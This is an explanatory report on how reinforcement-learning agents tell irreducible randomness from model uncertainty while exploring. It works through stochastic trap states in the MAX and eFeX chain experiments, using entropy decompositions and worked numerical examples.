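# Environmental Risk and Model Uncertainty in Exploring Agents: What Stochastic Trap States Test

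## Two reasons an agent cannot predict what happens next

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, observes what happens, and adjusts its behavior. The environment might be a maze, a video game or a stretch of road. The agent usually starts without knowing how the environment works, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

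An agent may fail to predict what happens next because the outcome is random, like the roll of a die, or because the agent has seen too little of that part of the environment. More experience removes only the second kind of uncertainty. An agent that confuses the two may study noise forever, avoid places that are merely new to it, or enter a dangerous place out of curiosity. To test for this confusion, researchers put a state with random outcomes in the agent's way and watch how it responds. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019) called such a state a "stochastic trap" in *Model-Based Active Exploration*.

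### States, models and ensembles

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as pressing the accelerator. The step to the next state is a transition, and the environment's transition function gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. A reward is a number that scores each action in each state. Together, these form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for such problems. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes this setting. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

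The agent doesn't know the transition function, but it can learn an approximation called a dynamics model. The model takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next state. With a decent dynamics model, the agent can work out where a plan would probably lead before trying it.

A forecast alone does not show how much data supports it. "50% left, 50% right" might be based on ten thousand observations or on none. One common remedy is to train an ensemble of dynamics models, as Shyam and colleagues did using different subsets of the agent's history. The models tend to make similar forecasts where the agent has plenty of data. Where data is sparse, they extrapolate differently and disagree, so disagreement is a sign of missing data.

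An agent can then use that sign to guide its exploration. In the usual scheme, which Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) describe in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent adds an intrinsic reward, a bonus it computes for itself, to the task's reward. The bonus might be the models' disagreement or the prediction error, which is the gap between the next state the agent predicted and the one it observed. These two bonuses differ greatly once the environment contains noise.

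### Environmental risk, model uncertainty and the word "risk"

Environmental risk is randomness in outcomes that remains however much data the agent collects. Model uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of data, and more experience would remove it. Badings and colleagues illustrate both with a car. Environmental risk is present because the car won't reach exactly the same speed each time the driver pushes the accelerator with the same force, due to small effects that nobody can realistically track. Model uncertainty is present if the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg. The weight affects how the car accelerates, but it isn't random, and a better scale would remove the uncertainty. The two often mix, as when an agent knows that an outcome is random but has only a rough idea of the odds.

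Much of the literature uses the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" instead, from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, as *It's all in your head* (2026) explains. That paper also defends an old philosophical position on which every probability expresses somebody's degree of belief, dice included. One can accept this and still need the distinction, because an exploring agent has a practical question to answer: would another observation change the forecast? (The answer does depend on what the agent is able to observe, and a hidden cause can look just like chance.)

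"Risk" is the word most likely to mislead. Shyam and colleagues use it for unlearnable noise and use "uncertainty" for what the agent can learn. The classic usage in economics comes from Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which uses "risk" when the distribution of outcomes is known and "uncertainty" when a case is too unusual to have a known distribution. Neither usage involves harm, but safety work defines risk in terms of harm. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has much the same definition.

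So a slot machine that pays out harmless random amounts is very risky in Shyam and colleagues' sense, though it poses no danger. A cliff edge in thick fog may be dangerous without being risky in their sense. From here on, this report uses "environmental risk" to mean only irremovable randomness, and "hazard" to mean a possible outcome that does harm, whether or not anyone knows its probability.

### Two coins

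*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two coins. The agent knows that coin A is fair. It knows that coin B is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal odds, but not which. The agent should forecast a 50% chance of heads on the next toss of either coin.

For a bet on a single toss, the coins are interchangeable. Knight made a similar point when he wrote that the difference between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty doesn't affect conduct when only a single instance is at issue. With two tosses, the odds differ. A comes out heads-heads a quarter of the time, while B comes out heads-heads half the time and never comes out mixed. One toss of B therefore shows how every later toss of B will land, but even a thousand tosses of A would not change the forecast for the next one.

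This changes what the agent should do. Suppose it gets ten tosses, may choose the coin each time, and wants as many heads as possible. Always tossing A yields five heads on average. A better policy is to toss B first, stay with it if it lands heads, and switch to A if it lands tails. That yields an average of 0.5 heads on the first toss and 0.75 on each of the other nine, or 7.25 in all. An agent with only single-toss forecasts cannot find this policy, because its forecasts for the two coins are identical. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband et al., 2021) argues more generally that, for a broad class of decisions, an agent needs good joint forecasts of several outcomes rather than just good forecasts of each one separately.

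### Splitting the entropy

The standard way to quantify the difference is with entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy H is the sum of −p ln p, in units called nats. An outcome that is certain has entropy 0. A fair coin flip has entropy ln 2, about 0.693 nats, which is the maximum for two outcomes.

Take an ensemble of N models whose forecasts are p₁ to p_N, and let p̄ be their average. Then:

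H(p̄) = (1/N) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)] + disagreement

The total entropy of the averaged forecast equals the average entropy of the models' individual forecasts, which measures environmental risk, plus the disagreement between the models, which measures model uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why average entropy represents randomness. If we assume one model is true, there is no doubt about which model is right, so any spread left in its forecast must be randomness. Since the agent doesn't know which model is true, it averages the entropy over all of them.

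For coin A, every model forecasts a 50% chance of heads. For coin B, half the models forecast heads for certain and half forecast tails for certain. Coin C is a mixed case that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both rates equally likely.

| Coin | Models' forecasts of heads | Total entropy | Average entropy (environmental risk) | Disagreement (model uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
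| A | all 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 100% or 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| C | 90% or 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Total entropy is the same in every row, so an agent that looked only at that could not tell these coins apart. If coin C is tossed once and lands heads, the odds that it favors heads rise from even to nine to one, and the forecast probability of heads on the next toss rises to 82%. With the two models weighted nine to one, disagreement falls from 0.368 to 0.146, but the environmental risk is still 0.325. With more tosses, disagreement tends towards zero while the environmental risk remains 0.325.

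Disagreement also equals the expected information gain, the amount by which the agent should expect the next observation to change its beliefs about how the environment works. A toss of coin B moves the agent from even odds to certainty whichever way it lands, a change of exactly ln 2, while a toss of coin A changes none of its beliefs. Shyam and colleagues derive the equality in general and stress that the agent can compute this gain from its current models before it acts. This makes disagreement useful for exploration, because the agent can seek out informative observations instead of finding them by chance.

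With a forecast of 50%, the agent has a prediction error of one half on every toss of coin A. On coin B, its error is one half on the first toss and zero after that. An agent rewarded for prediction error will therefore end up tossing A forever, whereas an agent rewarded for disagreement tosses B once and stops. Caron and colleagues describe the same failure in noisy environments, where a bonus for prediction error can keep drawing the agent back to places it already understands.

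### How far to trust the split

The arithmetic is exact for the coins because the list of possible coins is complete and the odds are given, but a learning agent has neither a complete list nor given odds. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) brought the split into decision-making with neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, and it has since become the usual formula. But Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that with finite data both terms are only estimates of the uncertainty that further experience would and wouldn't remove, and that these estimates can be far off. For example, if every model in an untrained ensemble happens to forecast 50%, the models agree perfectly, so the formula counts total ignorance as environmental risk. With a single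 model, the formula always gives zero model uncertainty, however little data the model was trained on, because there is no other model to disagree with it.

Real ensembles can show a milder version of this. Osband and colleagues generated random classification problems and measured how far each method's forecasts fell from those of an observer with full knowledge of the problem (lower is better). On single forecasts, one plain network scored 0.129 and an ensemble 0.128. On ten forecasts made jointly, where knowing what one doesn't know should help, the ensemble was barely better, scoring 1.356 to the network's 1.367. When they gave each member of the ensemble its own fixed random function as a starting point, so that members would keep differing wherever data had not corrected them, the joint score fell to 1.015. The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends a good deal on how it is built.

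Researchers also disagree about how to define model uncertainty, and their definitions conflict for coin B. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to "always heads" and "always tails". If model uncertainty is measured by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, the learner's is as high as it can be. Other researchers measure it by how many hypotheses remain, which puts it close to the minimum, since only two are left. Disagreement seems the better measure for an agent deciding what to explore, because it tracks how much the next toss would reveal.

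Their other objection is harder to dismiss. They cite experiments in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. If the two estimates rise and fall together, the agent effectively has only one measure of uncertainty. A state with pure noise and plenty of data is a good place to check for this, because the estimate of environmental risk should be high there and the estimate of model uncertainty low.

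### Three different traps

The word "trap" is almost as ambiguous as "risk". A stochastic trap is a state with random outcomes that can hold the attention of an agent that mistakes noise for something learnable. Coin A is a stochastic trap for an agent rewarded for prediction error. The agent wastes time there, but it could leave at any time.

A small reward can also trap an agent by giving it a reason to stop exploring. Shyam and colleagues used a chain of states in which staying at the left end, near the start, gives a reward of 0.001 and staying at the far right end gives a reward of 1. An agent that settles for the smaller reward will never discover the larger one. This can happen without any randomness. Confusingly, they altered the same left-end state to make their stochastic trap.

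An irreversible trap is a state the agent cannot leave or recover from, such as a fall or permanent damage. Simulated experiments often hide this problem because they return the agent to the start when an episode ends, which does not happen to a physical robot that falls down a stairwell.

The remedies conflict. Curiosity gets an agent away from the small reward, and curiosity driven by disagreement rather than error gets it past the noise, but that same curiosity may destroy it at the edge of an irreversible trap. Suppose that tails in the coin example now breaks the agent's arm. Coin A's randomness, which an explorer could safely ignore before, is now a good reason not to toss it. Tossing coin B would still provide ln 2 of information, but with a 50% chance of a broken arm, so it is sensible to look at both faces first.

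High model uncertainty can therefore be a reason to explore, or to hold back until there is a safer way to find out. Environmental risk can be something to ignore or to avoid. Each experiment with trap states has to test whether the agent responds to each kind of uncertainty as its situation requires.

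## The chain with a random end state: the 2019 test of Model-Based Active Exploration

Shyam and colleagues, at the Swiss company NNAISENSE, introduced the stochastic trap to test a single exploration method, their own Model-Based Active Exploration (MAX). A MAX agent plans its way towards whatever its models disagree about, and they wanted to know whether a patch of pure noise would mislead it. The method is called "active" in contrast to reactive exploration, in which an agent finds something new by chance, receives a bonus for it, and keeps returning until the bonus has worn off. MAX tries to predict where something new is likely to turn up. Its only task is to explore, and it aims to learn the environment's transition function in as few steps as it can.

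### Why disagreement equals expected information gain

MAX's reward rests on an equality that takes a few lines to derive. For a fixed state and action, let T be one candidate model of the environment, p(T) the agent's current degree of belief in it, and p(s′|T) the probability that T gives to the next state s′. Averaging over the candidates gives the agent's overall forecast, p(s′) = Σ_T p(T) p(s′|T).

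Now suppose the agent acts and lands in s′. Its belief in each candidate moves from p(T) to p(T|s′). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, gives the size of that move:

gain(s′) = Σ over T of p(T|s′) × ln [p(T|s′) / p(T)]

If no belief moves, every ratio is 1 and the gain is zero. Before acting, the agent doesn't know where it will land, so it weights each possible gain by its own forecast:

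expected gain = Σ over s′ of p(s′) × gain(s′)

Taken literally, this means redoing the learning once for every place the agent might land, which is far too slow with neural networks. Bayes' rule offers a way out. It states that p(T|s′) = p(s′|T) p(T) / p(s′). After substitution, p(T) cancels inside the logarithm and p(s′) cancels outside it:

expected gain = Σ over T of p(T) × Σ over s′ of p(s′|T) × ln [p(s′|T) / p(s′)]

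No updated belief appears in this line, so the current models' forecasts are enough to compute it. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of two logarithms and collecting terms gives:

expected gain = H(p̄) − Σ over T of p(T) × H(p_T)

This is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the separate forecasts, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. When the models are equally trusted, it equals the disagreement in the coin table. For example, coin C lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Whichever way it lands, the agent's belief moves from even odds to nine to one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between those two beliefs is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats, which matches the coin's disagreement in the table. Caron and colleagues rederive the equality for ensembles whose networks forecast both the next state and the reward.

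The algebra holds for degrees of belief, which a few trained networks can only approximate. Shyam and colleagues justify the approximation by arguing that models that fit the data badly would have negligible weight, so a few models that all fit well can be weighted equally. That seems fair for transitions the agent has seen. For other transitions, the networks' predictions depend on their random starting parameters and the training procedure, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that the spread of those predictions matches the agent's actual ignorance.

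### From the formula to an exploring agent

MAX uses disagreement as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which it solves in simulation. The simulated environment has the same states and actions as the real one and starts from the agent's current state. At each simulated step, the program picks one of the models at random, draws the next state from that model's forecast, and returns the disagreement for the state and action just used as the reward.

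On the chain, the ensemble consisted of three neural networks, each of which took in a state and an action and returned a probability for every possible next state. The agent acted at random for the first three episodes to collect training data. After that, it planned each step with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible action sequences and judges each branch by playing out random continuations. Each search ran for 25 rounds, with five random continuations each time the tree grew. The agent then took the first action of the best plan, recorded where it landed, discarded the tree and trained all three networks again. Because the agent makes a new plan after every step, it doesn't keep pursuing a bonus that has already disappeared.

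One simplification in this scheme matters for the trap. Within a single plan, a transition has the same reward every time it is repeated, although in reality the agent would learn much of what it could from the first visit. Shyam and colleagues noticed that this made their agent plan to loop between a pair of uncertain states instead of visiting many different ones.

### Fifty states in a row

Ian Osband and others had already used the chain in 2016 as a simplified version of a problem called RiverSwim. Shyam and colleagues made it harder. Their main version had 50 states, numbered 0 to 49, and the agent started each episode in state 1. An episode lasted 59 steps, nine more than the number of states. In each state the agent could choose LEFT or RIGHT, but the researchers randomly swapped the effects in about half of the states, so that RIGHT moved the agent left and vice versa. If the agent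 tried to move past either end, it stayed where it was.

The far end is 48 moves from the start, so an agent that makes no mistakes has only 11 steps to spare, and each wrong move uses up two of them. Always choosing the same action fails at the first state where the actions are swapped. Random actions are very unlikely to reach the far end, because the chance roughly halves with every state added to the chain. To get there, an agent has to remember which states have swapped actions and use its few spare steps to test new states.

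Shyam and colleagues compared the agents only on coverage, the share of the chain's 100 state-action pairs tried so far, and did not count the rewards at the two ends. MAX reached 100% in a median of about 15 episodes over 100 runs. Two baselines reached about 40% in 60 episodes.

Both baselines were versions of the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action and has no model of where actions lead. One gave the agent a bonus the first time it made each transition. The other, Bootstrapped DQN, kept ten separate value estimates and followed a randomly chosen one in each episode, in the hope that at least one would be too high for an unfamiliar state and lead the agent there. Shyam and colleagues tried more settings for each baseline than for MAX, but they could not reproduce the results originally published for Bootstrapped DQN. They estimated that MAX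 would still be about ten times faster than those published results.

The gap is large, but MAX differed from the baselines in at least two ways, since it planned with a dynamics model and had a better reward for exploring. Ratzlaff, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration*, came closer to isolating the effect of the reward. They used the same code to test several exploration rewards on a chain of 40 states, running each three times. MAX quickly explored to the far end. Agents rewarded for prediction error or for the variance of their models' forecasts also made progress, but less efficiently. A DQN that explored only through occasional random actions never got past 40% of the chain. Ratzlaff and colleagues changed some of the settings, using five networks and a different search rule, so their curves don't exactly match the originals. Still, their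 result suggests that the choice of reward matters even where nothing is random.

MAX solves the chain even though its planner typically looks only about five states ahead in 25 rounds of search, and the far end is 48 moves away. Shyam and colleagues attribute this success to what they call the uncertainty gradient. Every episode begins at the left, so the networks have the most data on the left-hand states, and their predictions differ least there. Disagreement rises gradually towards the right, so an agent that moves step by step towards higher disagreement will reach unexplored states that were beyond its search at the start. Without this gradient, they concede, MAX's search for a plan would be no better than random search.

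### A coin flip next to the start

Shyam and colleagues made the trap by changing only state 0, immediately to the left of the start. Whichever action the agent chose there, it was equally likely to stay in state 0 or move to state 1. The odds never changed, so after enough visits there was nothing left to learn. An agent that entered state 0 would leave after two steps on average.

MAX still explored this version of the chain, but it took longer. The slowdown is the more interesting result because the derivation gives a well-informed agent no reason to seek out state 0. Shyam and colleagues attribute the slowdown to how the networks learn. In the rest of the chain, the same state and action always lead to the same next state. In state 0, the networks have to fit different outcomes for identical inputs, so their forecasts become sensitive to the particular outcomes in the training data and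 can differ by chance. This disagreement occurs right beside the start, where it masks the weaker signal from the unexplored states on the right.

The trap creates a local peak in uncertainty where uncertainty would otherwise be lowest. An agent that looks five states ahead and moves toward the most uncertain state it finds may well head for the trap.

An example shows how large that bump might be. Suppose the three networks have learned that state 0 has two possible outcomes but give the first a probability of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Their average is 0.5, the true probability. The entropy of that average is 0.693 nats, the average entropy of the three forecasts is 0.638, and the difference of 0.055 counts as disagreement. For comparison, suppose the agent has never tried a transition, and two networks are certain that it leads right while the third is certain that it leads left.

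| Transition | Models' forecasts for one outcome | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap, loosely fitted models | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.638 | 0.055 |
| Trap, closely fitted models | 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.693 | 0.690 | 0.003 |
| Untried, confident models split two to one | 1, 1, 0 | 0.637 | 0 | 0.637 |

The real signal is nearly twelve times as strong as the false one, so MAX would easily choose it if both were equally close. An agent that sought total entropy would prefer the trap, however much data it had.

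They usually aren't equally close. If the agent is in state 1 and has explored everything up to state 20, the nearest untried transition is 19 moves away. That is far beyond a five-step search, so it adds nothing to any plan the agent considers. The route to the right offers only familiar states, on which the networks agree almost perfectly. A plan to go left and stay around state 0 has an expected value of about 0.16 nats, because the agent takes one step to get there and can expect to spend nearly three of the remaining four in the trap, at 0.055 nats each. The agent therefore goes left, even though it would learn very little from four steps in the trap.

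If the unexplored states had begun at state 4, the planner would have found the 0.637 within its five steps and gone right. On these numbers, the trap does little harm early on and more later, when the agent has to cross many familiar states after every return to the start. The 0.16 is also inflated because the plan counts the same 0.055 repeatedly, as in the loops that Shyam and colleagues observed.

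Each visit to the trap does add data, though. If the networks use it well, their forecasts move closer to 0.5 and to each other. In the table, disagreement falls to about a sixteenth when the spread of the forecasts shrinks to a quarter. That would explain why the trap only delayed MAX. For a prediction-error agent, more data would not bring the error down, just as it did not with coin A.

### How much of the disagreement is false?

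Some disagreement about state 0 is legitimate, because an agent that has seen only a few outcomes doesn't yet know that the odds are even. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that with the right kind of model and plenty of data, expected information gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. For an even two-way outcome, their formula reduces to 1/(2n). A disagreement of 0.055 nats would therefore be about right for an agent that had seen nine outcomes, but about eleven times too high for one that had seen a hundred.

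The agent has seen more than nine by the time it starts planning. Three episodes of random actions include, on average, about 28 steps taken from state 0, or 14 for each of the two actions. By the formula, the next observation provides about 0.036 nats of information. Part of the agent's early interest in the trap is therefore justified, and the failure is whatever disagreement among its models remains above 1/(2n) later on.

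The source of that excess is less clear than the original explanation suggests. In the general algorithm, each model trains on a different random sample of the agent's history, a procedure called bootstrap sampling. On the chain, Shyam and colleagues skipped this step because they had found that different random starting weights made the networks diverse enough. All three networks therefore had the same record of what happened in state 0. If that record contained 60 stays in 100 visits, all three should have estimated the probability of staying at about 0.6. Any differences between them must have come from their starting weights or from the course of training, such as the order of the data.

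Jain and Bates give some support to the decision to skip bootstrap sampling. In four image and text classification tasks, they measured how much of an ensemble's disagreement came from resampling the data and how much from random differences in training. The training differences contributed more in every task. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, resampling contributed only 11% as much as the training differences, but on their smallest dataset, with 900 images of skin lesions, it contributed 66% as much. An agent that has visited a state a few dozen times also has little data, so skipping bootstrap sampling may lose more of the disagreement there.

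*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises a more basic worry about what such ensembles measure. Young proves that when linear models have more parameters than data points and fit their data perfectly, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at a new point is proportional to the square of the scale of the starting weights. Doubling those weights therefore quadruples the variance on the same data. In simulations with 256 models, the formula had a median error of 1.9%.

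This would hardly matter in the ordinary chain, because the networks only need to disagree more about untried transitions than about familiar ones. With a trap, the agent has to weigh disagreement about untried transitions, which depends on the starting weights, against disagreement in state 0, much of which comes from noise in training. The theorem doesn't apply directly to MAX's networks, which are not linear, but it suggests that the strength of the trap could depend on a setting unrelated to the environment.

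Young also shows that the members of an ensemble can stop disagreeing while model uncertainty remains. One of Young's test problems closely resembles the trap chain. All the training data come from a place where outcomes are fair coin flips, and the unknown fact lies somewhere else, where a single observation would resolve much of the uncertainty. However many coin flips the learner sees, the uncertainty about the other place stays at 0.368 nats. Eight small networks, trained across many random versions of this problem, disagreed by 0.231 nats early in training but by only 0.00035 nats at the end, because they had all learned to give the same hedged forecast. MAX trains its networks on one agent's history instead, so the same collapse need not happen there. Yet the example qualifies the idea that experience removes model uncertainty, since a thousand more visits to state 0 won't reveal whether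 the actions in state 30 are swapped.

The entropy split can also make the opposite error to the one seen in the trap. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes a small network that estimates its own uncertainty by switching off random units, and that underestimated model uncertainty where the data were noisy. An agent with this fault might do very well in the trap chain, because it would stop seeking out state 0 at once, before it had learned the odds there, and would explore the other states instead. Coverage therefore doesn't show whether an agent ignores noise because it has learned the odds or because noise always leads it to underestimate its model uncertainty.

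### The design of the test

The evidence from the trap is much weaker than the evidence from the ordinary chain. The trap curve is a median of five runs, compared with 100 for the main result, and MAX is compared only with itself on the chain without a trap. The curve shows only coverage. Shyam and colleagues don't report the networks' disagreement in state 0, which would have tested their explanation directly. Their explanation is plausible and consistent with the arithmetic above, but a poor planner would produce the same kind of slowdown.

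One could separate the effects of the networks and the tree search by giving the same three networks a planner that sees the whole chain, or by giving the same planner exact probabilities. In *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) changed both at once. They replaced the networks with exact counts and the tree search with a method that carries distant rewards back to the agent, and found that the trap barely slowed their agent down. So the slowdown is avoidable, but it is still unclear how much of it came from the networks and how much from the search.

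Three networks is also a very small ensemble. For values scattered in a bell curve, a variance estimated from three of them has a standard deviation as large as its own average, so the false signal in state 0 could easily be double its typical size or close to nothing by chance. With 32 networks, the standard deviation would be about a quarter of the average. Shyam and colleagues varied the number of networks and the amount of search on the chain. They found that more of either generally helped, but that MAX worked efficiently even at the minimal settings. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) reports less favorable results from experiments with continuous states, where MAX with 16 or more networks beat a rival method but MAX with a small ensemble did significantly worse. Neither comparison shows how more networks would affect MAX in the trap.

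The largest gap in the test is that it didn't include a prediction-error agent, the kind the trap should catch. Shyam and colleagues argue that such an agent would keep returning to state 0 because that state is easier to reach than some distant unknown one. Their reasoning is sound but untested. Their existing baselines wouldn't have filled the gap either. The DQN with an exploration bonus was immune to the trap by construction, because its bonuses came from a look-up table that rewarded each new transition only once. State 0 has only four transitions, since two actions can each lead to two places, so the table would have given at most four bonuses there.

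A fair version of the missing comparison would need each agent's result on both chains. Ratzlaff and colleagues found that a prediction-error agent lags behind MAX even without a trap, so a slow run with the trap would show little about the trap's effect unless the agent slowed down by more than MAX did. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) provides direct evidence on noise and prediction error. It compared prediction-error and disagreement rewards in noisy environments and found that disagreement did better.

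Shyam and colleagues also tried MAX on noisy versions of two simulated robot tasks: Ant Maze, in which a legged robot explores a U-shaped maze, and Half Cheetah, a standard running task. These are much closer to practical problems than a row of 50 states. But noise makes a trap only if it is stronger in some places than in others, so these tasks test the confusion between noise and ignorance less directly. When Ratzlaff and colleagues ran MAX with 32 networks in the same kind of maze, it got through the maze, but after about 2,000 steps the networks' predictions grew more similar and exploration slowed. They suspect that this happened because all the networks were learning from the same experience. If so, this is the opposite of the problem in state 0, where the predictions of networks with the same experience differed for too long.

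### A trap without danger

Nothing bad happens in state 0, so the test measures misdirected curiosity, not the avoidance of danger. MAX would have no way to avoid a hazard there, because its reward contains only disagreement among its models. If every second visit to state 0 damaged the agent without slowing it down, MAX would choose the same actions and earn the same coverage score. Most of the damage might come before the agent makes its first plan, since the random warm-up alone puts it in state 0 for about 28 steps.

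## The same chain with exact counts, and mazes with hidden states

An agent can explore a chain of 50 states without neural networks. It can count how often each action has led from each state to each other state, and use the counts to calculate how much it still has to learn. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such an agent and called the method eFeX, for "efficient exploration". Like MAX, it seeks expected information gain, but it computes the gain exactly instead of estimating it from three networks.

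### A belief made of counts

For each state and action, eFeX keeps a number bᵢ for each possible destination i. Each bᵢ starts at a small value, the prior, and grows by 1 whenever that action takes the agent from that state to i. The agent's predicted probability of reaching i is bᵢ/B, where B is the sum of these numbers.

The same numbers also define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a plausibility to every possible set of transition probabilities. With two outcomes and b = (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. With b = (5, 5), the plausible values cluster around one half with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and with b = (50, 50) the standard deviation is 5 points.

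A Dirichlet belief is in effect an ensemble with infinitely many members, so the entropy split from the coin table applies to it. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues derived a formula for the disagreement, which they call the utility of an action:

utility = H(b/B) − [ψ(B + 1) − Σ (bᵢ/B) × ψ(bᵢ + 1)]

The first term is the entropy of the forecast, and the square bracket is the average entropy of all the candidate distributions. For a whole number n, the digamma function ψ(n + 1) equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus a constant of about 0.577, which cancels within the bracket. For (1, 1), the bracket is (1 + 1/2) − 1 = 0.5, so the utility is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats. For (5, 5), the bracket is 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10, or 0.646.

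| Belief b | Total entropy | Average entropy (environmental risk) | Utility (model uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| (5, 5) | 0.693 | 0.646 | 0.048 |
| (50, 50) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

The utility falls roughly as 1/(2B), so there is no room here for the false disagreement that lingered among MAX's networks.

But even exact calculations initially underestimate how much of the uncertainty about a fair coin is due to chance. At (1, 1), the formula attributes only 0.5 nats to chance, because the belief still includes coins that nearly always land the same way. It predicts that the other 0.193 nats will eventually disappear, but for a fair coin none of it does. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found errors of this kind in equally simple simulations, where expected information gain estimated the information from the next observation better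 than it estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty. That suits an explorer, which only has to choose its next step.

### What an untried action is worth

On the real chain, an action could lead to any of 50 states, and eFeX gives each a prior count of 0.002. A prior this small is equivalent to assuming that the action nearly always leads to the same state, without specifying which one. The forecast for an untried action has an entropy of ln 50, or 3.91 nats. The formula attributes 0.15 nats to chance and the other 3.76 to ignorance.

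| Times tried | Utility if the outcome was always the same | Utility in the trap, with outcomes split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

The trap's utilities are about twice those in the first table because the agent still allows for the 48 destinations it has never seen. The trap's utility also stays nearly twice that of an ordinary transition tried equally often, but both soon become negligible compared with the utility of an untried action.

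Much of this contrast comes from the prior. With a prior of 1 for each destination, an untried action would be worth only 0.41 nats, and ten identical outcomes would lower that only to 0.35, so the agent would find a familiar corridor nearly as attractive as unexplored ground. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues report that their results are not very sensitive to parameter choices, but that can hardly hold for changes this large. The small prior suits the chain because nearly all of its transitions are deterministic.

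### Bringing distant utilities within reach

An agent that looks five moves ahead can't detect a large utility 19 moves away. eFeX therefore replaces MAX's tree search with value iteration, a standard planning method. Value iteration gives every state a provisional value, then repeatedly resets it to the utility of the state's best action plus the slightly discounted value of the states that action is likely to lead to. Each round spreads the value of an untried transition to more distant states, until it reaches the agent's state. eFeX discounts by a factor of 0.9999 per step, so a utility 19 moves away keeps 99.8% of its value.

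Suppose again that the agent is in state 1 and has explored everything up to state 20. Walking there and trying something new takes 20 steps and gains 3.76 nats, not counting anything beyond. If the agent spends the 20 steps around state 0 instead, it will be in the trap for about 13 of them. With only two outcomes seen for each action there, the planner values those visits at 13 × 0.44, or 5.7 nats, so the agent stays near the trap. (This is an overestimate because eFeX, like MAX, doesn't account for utilities falling during the plan.) With four outcomes seen for each action, the value drops to 3.1 nats and the agent heads right. On these numbers, eFeX should make no more than a handful of visits to the trap before leaving.

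The experimental results are consistent with this explanation. On the ordinary chain, eFeX tried every transition in a median of 11 episodes, while MAX took 18, including three of random warm-up. Adding the trap barely slowed eFeX and made its lead over MAX much larger.

### What slowed MAX down?

eFeX changed both the belief and the planner, so we can't tell from its success which of the two had limited MAX. We can roughly estimate what would happen if only one of them changed.

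If an agent with exact counts and the short search has tried every nearby action ten times, five steps to the right over familiar ground are worth 5 × 0.055, or about 0.27 nats. Going left and staying around the trap is worth about 0.41 nats, so the agent goes left. A short-sighted planner is therefore enough to cause a slowdown, even when the beliefs are perfect.

If the networks are paired with value iteration, the illustrative figures from the last section give thirteen visits to the trap a total value of about 0.7 nats, at 0.055 each, and one untried transition a value of 0.64. These values are close, and the other unexplored states further right would probably make moving right the better choice. The search therefore seems the more likely cause of the problem, although the figures for the networks are invented and a larger false disagreement would make the trap the better choice.

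The size of the ensemble may also have mattered. Disagreement among three models can never exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats, even for an untried action. eFeX assigns such an action more than three times that value, so untried actions stand out much more clearly against the trap.

### Places that look alike

Counting works only if the agent knows which state it is in. On the chain, every state has its own label, but in a building with identical corridors the agent may see the same thing in many places, which is called aliasing. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) uses an environment with 105 locations and only six tile colors. An agent that counted transitions by color there would combine counts from places that share only a color.

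eFeX handles aliasing with a clone-structured causal graph, a model that gives each observation several hidden nodes, known as clones. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023) sets out the model's main constraint, which is that each hidden node always produces the same observation. Every clone of "gray" looks gray, so the agent has to learn only how the clones connect.

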